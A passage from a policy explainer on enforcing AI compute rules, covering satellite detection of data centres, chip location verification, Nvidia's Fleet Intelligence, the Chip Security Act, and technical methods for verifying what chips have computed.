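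Another reason they expect detection to weaken around that size is that smaller sites use more ordinary cooling equipment. A building of about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, can hold 10,000 H100s, but an array of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual. An operator with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container.

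| Size of site | Typical cooling | How common the equipment is elsewhere | Data centres worldwide at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m², 43% of larger ones | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s, about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices | Between the figures above and below |
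| 100 H100s, about 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Similar packaged units: 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

False alarms are also a problem. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, then in a country with a million sizeable buildings it would produce a thousand false leads, about as many as there are data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Somebody would have to check each lead by other means.

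Electricity records can narrow the list of possible sites. An AI data centre draws nearly constant power, while most commercial buildings use much less at night, but cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. A cluster of 100 H100s uses no more power than a medium-sized business, of which there are millions. The records also belong to electricity companies, so a foreign inspector would need their cooperation. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a country can refuse them entry to its airspace.

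### Detection and falling thresholds

Whether a limit of 10 megawatts is good enough depends on what the government is trying to enforce. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, H100s would need this long to reach three of the thresholds in laws and treaty proposals:

| H100s at the site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
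| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |

A site just small enough to escape satellites would take most of a year to reach the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which gives whistle-blowers and tax inspectors some time to notice it. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ within a month. A treaty that banned training above 10²⁴, as Scher and colleagues propose, would have to catch sites with 1,000 chips or fewer, which satellites are of little use in finding. Chips that did twice as much work per watt would halve all these times, because a 10-megawatt site would then hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s.

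Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before the rest of enforcement does. They divide the task into monitoring chips in declared sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. Inspectors can monitor and track chips one by one, so a lower threshold adds work, but the methods remain usable. Smaller undeclared sites are harder to find because they look more like other buildings. If the owner is also trying to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undiscovered, although they think the largest would be hard to conceal.

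A good system for tracking new chips would narrow the search to chips made before the system started. Those chips would fall further behind the newest ones every year, but they would not become harmless. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same hidden chips could do nine times as much useful training after two years.

### Training across several sites

An observer who counts sites one at a time can also misjudge the size of the largest training run. In a 2025 study for Epoch, Rahman, Sevilla and Troynikov found that a developer could synchronise several very large data centres to train one model. Their example uses 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre to connect 23 sites that together draw 10 gigawatts. This helps the developer because no single local grid has to supply all that electricity.

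These sites average 435 megawatts, more than forty times the size that Clymer's classifier could find, so all of them would be easy to detect in satellite images. But the images wouldn't show that the sites were working on the same model. An observer who assumed that each site trained its own model would underestimate the largest run by a factor of about 23. This error hardly matters for enforcing a threshold of 10²⁶, because at 1 kilowatt per H100 and 40% utilisation each site could pass the threshold by itself in about a week. It matters much more for forecasting what the leading developers can do, and for any limit that applies to a single cluster's speed. The American rule of November 2026 addresses this by counting linked data centres together, but BIS would still need to find out that they were linked.

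Rahman's 2026 simulation suggests that a well-funded developer could in principle spread a large run over many clusters, each too small for thermal or electrical monitoring to find. Its recommendations therefore include tracking chips, examining company accounts and encouraging whistle-blowers.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

Chip tracking usually means checking a chip's distance from a computer at a known location, called a landmark server. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret cryptographic key, and the server measures how long this took. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200 × *t* kilometres there and back, so the distance to the chip is

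*d* ≤ 100 × *t* kilometres

A reply over fibre within 1 millisecond places the chip within 100 kilometres of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment at both ends adds delay. Radio signals in air travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so an inspector worried about sophisticated cheating should allow for 150 kilometres.

For export controls, even a loose limit on a chip's location can be enough. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, China's southernmost province. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, even with the allowance for radio. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out China, which is harder to achieve on an ordinary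 network. Using more servers narrows the area considerably, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports mandatory tracking, describes pinging a dozen or more servers in different places.

Satellite positioning would be more precise than timing a chip's replies but easier to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Tampering can only lengthen the delay before a reply. Autumn Dorsey, then at the conservative Heritage Foundation, explains in the Washington Examiner that a longer delay enlarges the area where the chip could be, which looks suspicious. But a chip that is where it should be also replies slowly when the network is congested. A slow reply is therefore only a reason to investigate, though a fast one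 is strong evidence that the chip is there.

All this assumes that the reply comes from the chip. If someone extracted the secret key, another computer near the server could reply in the chip's place. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that modern GPUs can already prove their identity cryptographically. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, as Dorsey (2026) also notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. A demonstration with a cooperative owner shows that the timing and signatures work, but not how long the keys would stay secret from a state's engineers who had the chip in a laboratory and plenty of time.

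The inspector must also know which chips should respond, so IAPS recommends combining the method with a central chip registry. Without one, nobody would notice a chip that had never responded.

Even with a registry, a chip that doesn't respond may have been smuggled or may just be offline. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says that measuring delay reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. If an operator has 100,000 registered chips and 1% of them are offline for innocent reasons at any time, a smuggler could hide a few hundred missing chips among those 1,000 for a while, but probably not for months. IAPS suggests using delay as a first check, followed by a video tour or a visit when something looks wrong. Visits are better evidence because an operator could stage a video or generate one with AI.

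The 2024 IAPS paper estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is cheap compared with even one large smuggling case, although the estimate presumably excludes the cost of staff to follow up on thousands of chips that don't respond.

Owners already use related technology to locate their own chips. Google tracks its in-house AI chips and others across its data centres for security, according to two sources quoted by Reuters. A government would need such tracking to work even if the owner, unlike Google, didn't want it to.

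### Nvidia's tracking requirement

Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described it as optional for customers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters at the time that the tool could identify the country a chip was in, but did not confirm whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

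On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came in the same week that Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the company's compliance with export controls.

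A hundred thousand chips is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count. Until now they have also belonged to customers who volunteered, which smugglers would not do. The new requirement should bring in some reluctant customers, but it covers only neoclouds, so a trading company that claims to be buying servers for its own use appears to fall outside it.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on each server that collects measurements and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The US government then sees the results during audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool verifies for the Commerce Department which chips a provider has and where they are.

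Accounts differ on who verifies a chip's location. TecnoAndroid reports that the customer uses the tool to prove the location to BIS, while TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia verifies it during BIS inspections. In both accounts, Nvidia, which profits from selling chips, holds any evidence that a customer has misused them. Nvidia would risk a great deal by hiding such evidence, but BIS would be in a stronger position if it could check the chips itself.

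TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia also gave no starting date or exact method for checking locations, and TechRadar notes that it named no penalties for customers who refuse. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses communication delays and measurements from the servers. If so, it works at least partly like the method above. Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper chips but offers cryptographic proof of identity only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, so for them BIS would have to rely more on the honesty of whoever runs the server.

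Because the government can withhold future chips, operators may accept tracking of the ones they already have. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules were already taking up honest customers' time. He would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped his customers get approval.

### The Chip Security Act

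Nvidia could drop its requirement at any time, but the Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory for advanced AI chips that American companies export. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

In June 2026 its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill. Under Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would have 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on the tracking methods it planned to use, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue the final rule. Every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country would then need a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether anyone had illegally diverted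 it.

Besides pinging, the seller would be permitted to rely on regular audits at the customer's site, or on regular statements from an American company that it still has all its chips under its secure control. The department could demand different mechanisms for different regions and customers, asking little of a trusted American company in Norway and much more of an unknown start-up in Malaysia. But if it accepted written statements too readily, it would mostly be relying on declarations that a dishonest company could also sign.

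The final rule could require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip was where it should be. The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, which would amount to an international registry of American AI chips, excluding those inside the United States. Chips already abroad would come under the rule only when somebody re-exported or transferred them, so most of the 20.2 million would stay outside the system at first.

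The department would have to assess possible improvements two years after enactment and every year for the next three years. Each assessment would include the expected cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale. That figure would be more useful than any demonstration so far, because tracking deters smugglers only if defeating it costs more than they can earn from the chips.

The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final defence bill, as House and Senate leaders already had. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the talks, who also said the text had changed little. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century. If the Act became law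 before the end of the year, the tracking rule would be due by the end of 2027.

### Is tracking feasible, and is it worth the trouble?

The industry's main public objection has been that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's technical staff apparently said otherwise in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the Act, said their reaction was that of course they could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

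Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later weakens the claim of infeasibility more than Foster's recollection does, since the company would hardly impose a tool on its customers if it thought the tool couldn't work. "Untested" is a fairer complaint, because nobody has published a trial in which skilled opponents tried to move chips without the system detecting it.

Nvidia has also argued that the problem is too small to justify the effort. Infobae reports that in October 2026 the company said the authorities and the press had found only a negligible amount of diversion compared with the computing capacity China already has. Investigators are bound to have found less than the total, though, and better tracking would help to show how much less. Tracking does nothing about renting, which the Institute for Progress estimates gives China more computing power than smuggling does, because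 a chip that a Chinese company uses remotely stays where the exporter said it would be. But if the November rule makes renting harder, smuggling becomes more attractive, and the case for tracking improves.

The benefit would come mainly from deterrence. In the earlier example of a reseller facing a $50 million fine, a detection rate of 20% was enough to make diverting 1,000 chips unprofitable. Regular pings should detect the absence of 1,000 chips far more often than that, but they would deter resellers only if someone investigated missing responses and could penalise the person responsible. A front company that closes as soon as its servers have gone would still escape punishment.

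Some supporters and opponents stand to gain or lose money. Six companies that track international shipments have endorsed the Act, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, and could gain business from it. Nvidia could face new compliance costs, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The cost depends on the method, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that pinging was the cheapest, Infobae reports. The same article says pinging is also the hardest to evade, so there seems little reason to prefer written statements unless a customer cannot or will not allow pings.

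Foreign customers may not trust chips that report to an American company or government. In late July 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues", alleging that Nvidia's chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The regulator attributed the claim to unnamed American experts and had its own reasons to discourage Chinese companies from buying American chips. Still, buyers in India or the Gulf might reasonably ask what else a tracking system could reveal or do, and some could turn to Chinese suppliers.

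How much a location check reveals depends on its design. A ping needs to disclose only a chip's identity and the delay. Fleet Intelligence also reports power use and temperature, which is much more than an export inspector needs. The June text would require the Commerce Department to prioritise reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity, but only when it developed later improvements. The department could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much.

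CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, overstates one safeguard when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Under Huizenga's June text, nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a physical change to the hardware, but this wording does not prohibit the department from requiring one. A customer worried about remote shut-off would want an explicit ban.

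Backers have also tried to offer foreign buyers something in return. The original Senate bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, presented chip security as a way to give partner countries larger and faster shipments. The June version only asks the department to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with tracking. If Washington did relax them, that might appeal to a country such as Malaysia, which has needed a licence for all advanced chips since November.

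If officials discovered that a chip had moved to China, the Act would give them no way to disable it. They could pursue the seller, but the new owner would keep the chip. Infobae reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review he would propose a stricter law in 2027, requiring each advanced processor to check for a valid licence before it connected. That would turn a system for finding chips into one for controlling them. Like any remote shut-off, it would depend on tamper-resistant hardware and could be abused.

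## Checking what chips have been used to compute

Even if inspectors knew where every chip was, they would still have to rely on the owners' accounts of what the chips had computed. Legal thresholds also rely on totals that developers report themselves. Researchers have designed several technical checks, and in 2026 a few of them tested their checks against deliberate attempts to disguise what chips were computing.

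*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into confirming that a developer's declared work happened as described and ruling out undeclared work. Repeating some of the training can confirm a declaration. Power meters, network recordings and counters inside the chips are better suited to exposing undeclared work at a known site.

Baker and colleagues consider rules on the use of thousands of chips for months, and governments determined to break those rules. A national regulator has an easier job with a company, because it can demand the company's logs and prosecute anyone who forges them.

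### Repeating parts of a training run

Many later proposals build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit. In Shavit's design, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights and computes a *hash* of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the snapshot. A server that the inspectors trust can store the hash. The developer also keeps a transcript of how it trained the model, so that inspectors can later repeat some of the training and check whether they get the same weights. Shavit adapted this check for regulators from *proof of learning*, which Jia and colleagues had devised to let a developer prove that it had trained a particular model.

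Repeating an entire run would take as much computing as the original, which for Llama 3.1-405B was 30.84 million chip-hours. Inspectors would therefore repeat only random samples. *SciCheck* (2026) describes one way to do this:

1. The developer divides the run into segments, each with the same number of training steps. For each segment it saves the complete state at the start, a list of the data used and the weights at the end.
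2. At regular intervals it combines the hashes of these records into a single hash and publishes it. After that, it can't change a record without the hash giving it away.
3. Only then does anyone draw the sample, using a random number that didn't exist when the developer published the hash. The developer therefore can't know in advance which segments the verifier will check.
4. The developer hands over the records for those segments, and the verifier confirms that they match the published hash.
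5. The verifier restores the state at the start of each segment and repeats the training steps. It then measures how far its own result is from the declared one, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

*OVIG* (2026) describes a similar design, in which each segment begins exactly where the previous one ended. If a developer left some training steps out of its declaration, a segment would therefore not lead to its declared end point.

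A re-run shows that the recorded training is genuine, but a regulator also needs to know that this training produced the model in question. *Training Witnesses* (2026) includes a check for this. The verifier computes a compact summary of the final model's weights and looks for the same summary in the signed training record.

### How many segments to check

The arithmetic is the same as for random audits of a chip registry. If a share *f* of the declared segments is false and inspectors re-run *n* segments at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

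*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of segments that are false | 10 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

A 95% chance of detection takes about 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the share of segments that are false. This number hardly depends on the length of the run, so sampling can work for very large runs. But the formula assumes that every false segment fails its check. If only half did, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of detecting a false share of 1%, instead of 95%.

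The cost depends on the length of the segments. Short segments are cheap to repeat, but the developer has to save more snapshots. *OVIG* treats this spacing as a setting that trades detail against the cost of evidence. The figures for Llama 3.1-405B give an idea of the scale, assuming 12 bytes of storage per parameter for a complete snapshot and 35% utilisation during the checks:

| Segments in the run | Storage for all snapshots | Share of the run that 300 checks repeat | Time on 1,000 H100s |
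|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 petabytes | 30% | Just over a year |
| 10,000 | 49 petabytes | 3% | 38 days |
| 100,000 | 490 petabytes | 0.3% | 4 days |

*SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by letting the developer delete everything except the drawn segments after each pass through the training data. Large language models often see most of their data only about once, so the draws would have to be more frequent. Llama's run took about 78 days on 16,384 chips. With daily draws and 100,000 segments, Meta would have needed to keep about 6 petabytes at a time, plus the segments already drawn. That is a lot of storage, but not out of proportion to a cluster of that size.

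Finding somewhere to do the re-running is harder, because the inspectors need the developer's weights, data and code, which are the secrets it most wants to protect. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a computation was correct without revealing anything else. But according to Ansari, Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient at this scale and suggested a neutral cluster that both sides trust. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, 1,000 H100s would cost $30 million, which major powers making a treaty could afford. Getting both sides to trust the cluster is harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order".

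### Why an honest re-run may not match

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU does many additions in parallel, and their order can vary with the type of chip and how the software schedules the work.

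*Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a correct computation may not exactly match an auditor's re-run. An auditor can allow a margin for rounding, as *SciCheck* does by measuring distance, but the margin has to be wide enough to pass honest developers and narrow enough to expose dishonest ones. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that if nobody can verify the errors, a cheating operator can plausibly deny cheating.

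The alternative is to make the computation exactly repeatable, so that the auditor needs no margin. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* pursues this for inference, and notes that DeepSeek's technical report on V4 describes software written to produce the same result every time. Developers also want repeatable results because they make faults easier to trace. If the practice spreads, inspectors will be able to re-run computations more easily without governments having to pay for it.

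Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, recognising data and code designed to pass a partial re-run. Nobody appears to have tested any of these re-running schemes on a frontier model.

### Accounting for the remaining hours

A re-run can confirm every segment a developer has declared without revealing a training run that the developer never mentioned. To address this, Scher and Thiergart propose *compute accounting*. A data centre records what all its chips did, and inspectors verify as many of the entries as they can. The operator then has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

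To rule out smaller hidden runs, inspectors have to verify a larger share of a data centre's chip-hours. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. A hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would take 40% of that capacity, so inspectors could rule it out by verifying a little over 60% of the chip-hours. A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would take 4%, so they would have to verify more than 96%.

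Chips may spend most of their time on something other than training. A data centre might declare that it spent 30% of the year training a model, 60% answering customers' queries and 10% idle. Inspectors could re-run samples of the training and perhaps of the queries, but they can't re-run idle time. To check that the chips were idle, they need a measurement taken at the time, such as how much power the chips drew.

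### Telling training from inference on a single chip

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban large training runs but allow inference, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart. Both involve a forward pass, but training adds a more demanding backward pass and then an optimiser update, which changes the parameters. Inspectors could look for signs of these extra steps. During the update, for example, the chip briefly draws less power because it is mostly moving data in and out of memory.

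In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Since then, four papers have reported one or something close to it.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell training from other work. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, sampled once a second. They made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The classifier was 98.2% accurate. It missed about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

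They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier in response. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left each of 20 families of disguise out of the classifier's examples in turn. It still caught at least 90% of the training in 15 of the families. For the hardest workloads, its accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%.

Collecting the readings adds almost no overhead. According to Rahman and Tajdari, an earlier method that relied on a detailed profiling tool made the chip's work take 13 to 54 times as long. But the operator's computer reports the readings, so an inspector can trust them only if the chip has some protection against tampering. Rahman and Tajdari assume this protection but do not test it. A cloud company monitoring its customers needs it less, because the company, not the customer, controls the machine.

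A false-alarm rate of 3% is also high for a large site. If the rate held at that scale, a data centre with 100,000 chips and no hidden training would produce about 3,000 false flags. If 1,000 of the chips were secretly training, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct. Inspectors could look for groups of flagged chips, since a large training run uses many chips at once, but an unusual legitimate job would probably produce a group of flags too.

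In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 to identify its work without relying on the operator's software. The probe belongs to the inspector and measures changes in the current up to ten million times a second. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. Reducing the sampling rate 256-fold made little difference, so inspectors could probably use slower and cheaper equipment.

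Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training. For each disguise, they used a classifier that had seen the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the dip in power during the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. They devised the rule for this disguise, so its success is weaker evidence about how well it would work against a new one.

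The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. A detector that misses some disguises can therefore still make cheating considerably more expensive.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a detector that is trained only on permitted work and raises an alarm at anything else, so nobody has to guess how an operator might disguise training. Scher and Thiergart proposed this approach in 2024, and Kimpson found no earlier test of it that used external sensors. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

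One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, because it is statistically compatible with anything from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. If each chip averaged one every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, and inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting on an alarm. Kimpson also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector.

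The method depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that a faulty recording sometimes makes the detector raise constant alarms, which at least alerts the inspector. In other cases the detector misses hidden training while appearing to work normally. Testing the detector on known training exposed one such failure, because it flagged only 0.17% of that training instead of 100%, but this test did not expose every kind. Inspectors would need close control over the recording, which means entering the data centre and supervising the work for a while.

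### Measuring a whole data centre

Putting a probe on every GPU would be a large installation, and an operator might refuse it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether a single meter on the building's supply could detect training instead. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results together, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, about once a second. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests arrive at random and the system constantly reshuffles them.

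The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down. Kimpson and colleagues tracked it with a technique from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the technique detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with false alarms in 1% of cases. A day contains 288 such observations, so an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day. For a whole day of monitoring, they therefore used a much stricter limit of false alarms in 0.1% of runs.

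Of eight ways to hide training, only an extreme form of one regularly defeated the method. It concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but over a day the method still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, it also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If this held for large models, a developer would need roughly two to four times the chips or the time, which would also make the run easier to notice by other means.

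These results all come from simulated data centres. The researchers chose many of the inference settings themselves, though they tried to make inference hard to distinguish from training. Nobody has yet tested the method on the power supply of a real multi-GPU site. Because the meter detects a rhythm rather than training itself, other synchronised work can also set it off. The largest real installation in any of the four studies was an eight-chip server in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments.

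### Recording what enters and leaves

A developer gains little from a hidden training run until the finished model or its outputs leave the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. A device on the network links would hash the traffic and give inspectors only the hashes, while the operator would keep the traffic itself. Inspectors could later pick a hash at random and request the data behind it, which a secure facility would check against the declared work without showing it to the inspectors.

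Traffic can also carry hidden messages in its timing or in technical fields that nobody normally reads, so the device would overwrite those fields and smooth out the timing. Optical splitters would let the operator see every bit that goes to the inspectors, so the operator could be sure that no secrets were leaking. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other supplied.

The sampling formula applies here too. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a false share of 0.1%. Even a share that small could matter. They estimate that a chatbot service sends about 200 bytes of packaging with each token, so a service producing a trillion tokens a day would send about 200 terabytes. A thousandth of that is 200 gigabytes, about a quarter the size of Llama 3.1-405B's weights at two bytes per parameter.

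The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts adding comparatively little. They leave others to develop the facility that would replay the data and the physical monitoring that would ensure no other link leaves the building. Both are probably harder to develop than the device.

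Scher and Thiergart prefer a cruder use of the network, the cap that leaves each group of chips with only a slow link to the outside. In one of their examples, a group of 128 chips trains a model with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each training step produces about 810 gigabytes of updates, which would take almost two hours to cross a link of one gigabit a second. The same link could carry more than 600,000 tokens of text a second, packaging included. Inspectors would only have to check the wiring, without seeing any code. But the cap becomes less effective as developers find ways to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread over several continents, connected by the ordinary internet.

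### Meters inside the chip

A chip could in principle report its own work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a meter that counts operations or clock cycles inside a protected part of the chip and signs the totals with a secret key. A verifier could then confirm that the totals came from that chip and that nobody changed them in transit. The paper also describes more detailed checks, in which a chip would confirm some property of the work to a regulator without revealing the customer's code or data.

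Nvidia's H100 already has some of the features this would need. Besides its operation counters, it has security features that let it accept only software with a valid signature and prove which software it is running, according to Ansari. But Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults and the security features for cloud companies whose customers share machines, so neither has to withstand physical tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari also reports that the protected mode then available worked on only one GPU at a time, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would extend it to several.

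Ansari compares three ways to build a proper meter:

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the counters that chips already have | Cheapest and quickest | Weakest against an owner who wants to cheat |
| Spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip | No single part to disable, and under 1% of an H100's transistors | Each circuit is physically exposed |
| Add a separate processor in a tamper-proof case | Easier to protect, and possible to fit to existing chips | One point of failure, and an unknown effect on speed |

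Nobody had published a working prototype of a secure meter when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026. Ansari proposes starting with the existing counters for domestic rules, where operators mostly cooperate, and developing the separate processor for treaties. Al Ramiah and colleagues' treaty proposal goes further than metering, because its chips would stop by themselves after a fixed number of operations.

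How secure a chip needs to be depends on who might attack it. Ansari argues that a well-equipped state could probably break into a single chip, but that breaking into thousands, one at a time, would be impractical. The hardware therefore needs to show inspectors whether somebody has opened it, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than withstand every attack. A flaw planted in the design or at the factory would be much more serious, because it would affect every chip of that type.

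### How close these methods are to use

Three reviews have judged how ready the methods are, and they seem to disagree:

| Method | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Ansari, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Unsolved technical problems | Needs more research |
| Identifying work from power and similar measurements | Probably difficult against a state, easier with temporary access to code | Unsolved technical problems | Usable now with cooperative operators, soon with others |
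| Monitoring or limiting network traffic | Speed limits likely feasible with minor changes to existing technology | Can be added to existing chips, but with technical and security problems | Limits outside the chip feasible soon, inside it speculative |
| Security hardware in or next to the chip | One add-on design possible in under two years | Severe security problems, and some chips may need replacing | Needs more research |
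| Physical inspection | Possible immediately | Not one of the six layers | Usable now |
| Whistle-blowers and interviews | Likely to be effective | Closest to ready, but effectiveness unclear | Not rated |

The sources disagree partly because they consider different opponents. Ansari rates workload identification "usable now" based on a study that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it. Scher and Thiergart assume that a powerful state is trying to hide it, so the two judgements can both be right about the same technology.

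The reviews also predate the experiments. Ansari wrote in April that nobody had systematically tested whether disguises could fool these classifiers, and Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later. Kimpson's results support Scher and Thiergart's guess that temporary access would make identification feasible, at least on one chip. The 2026 experiments justify more optimism than the reviews express about monitoring individual chips and small servers, but much less about monitoring a data centre with 100,000 chips, where the evidence still comes from a simulation.

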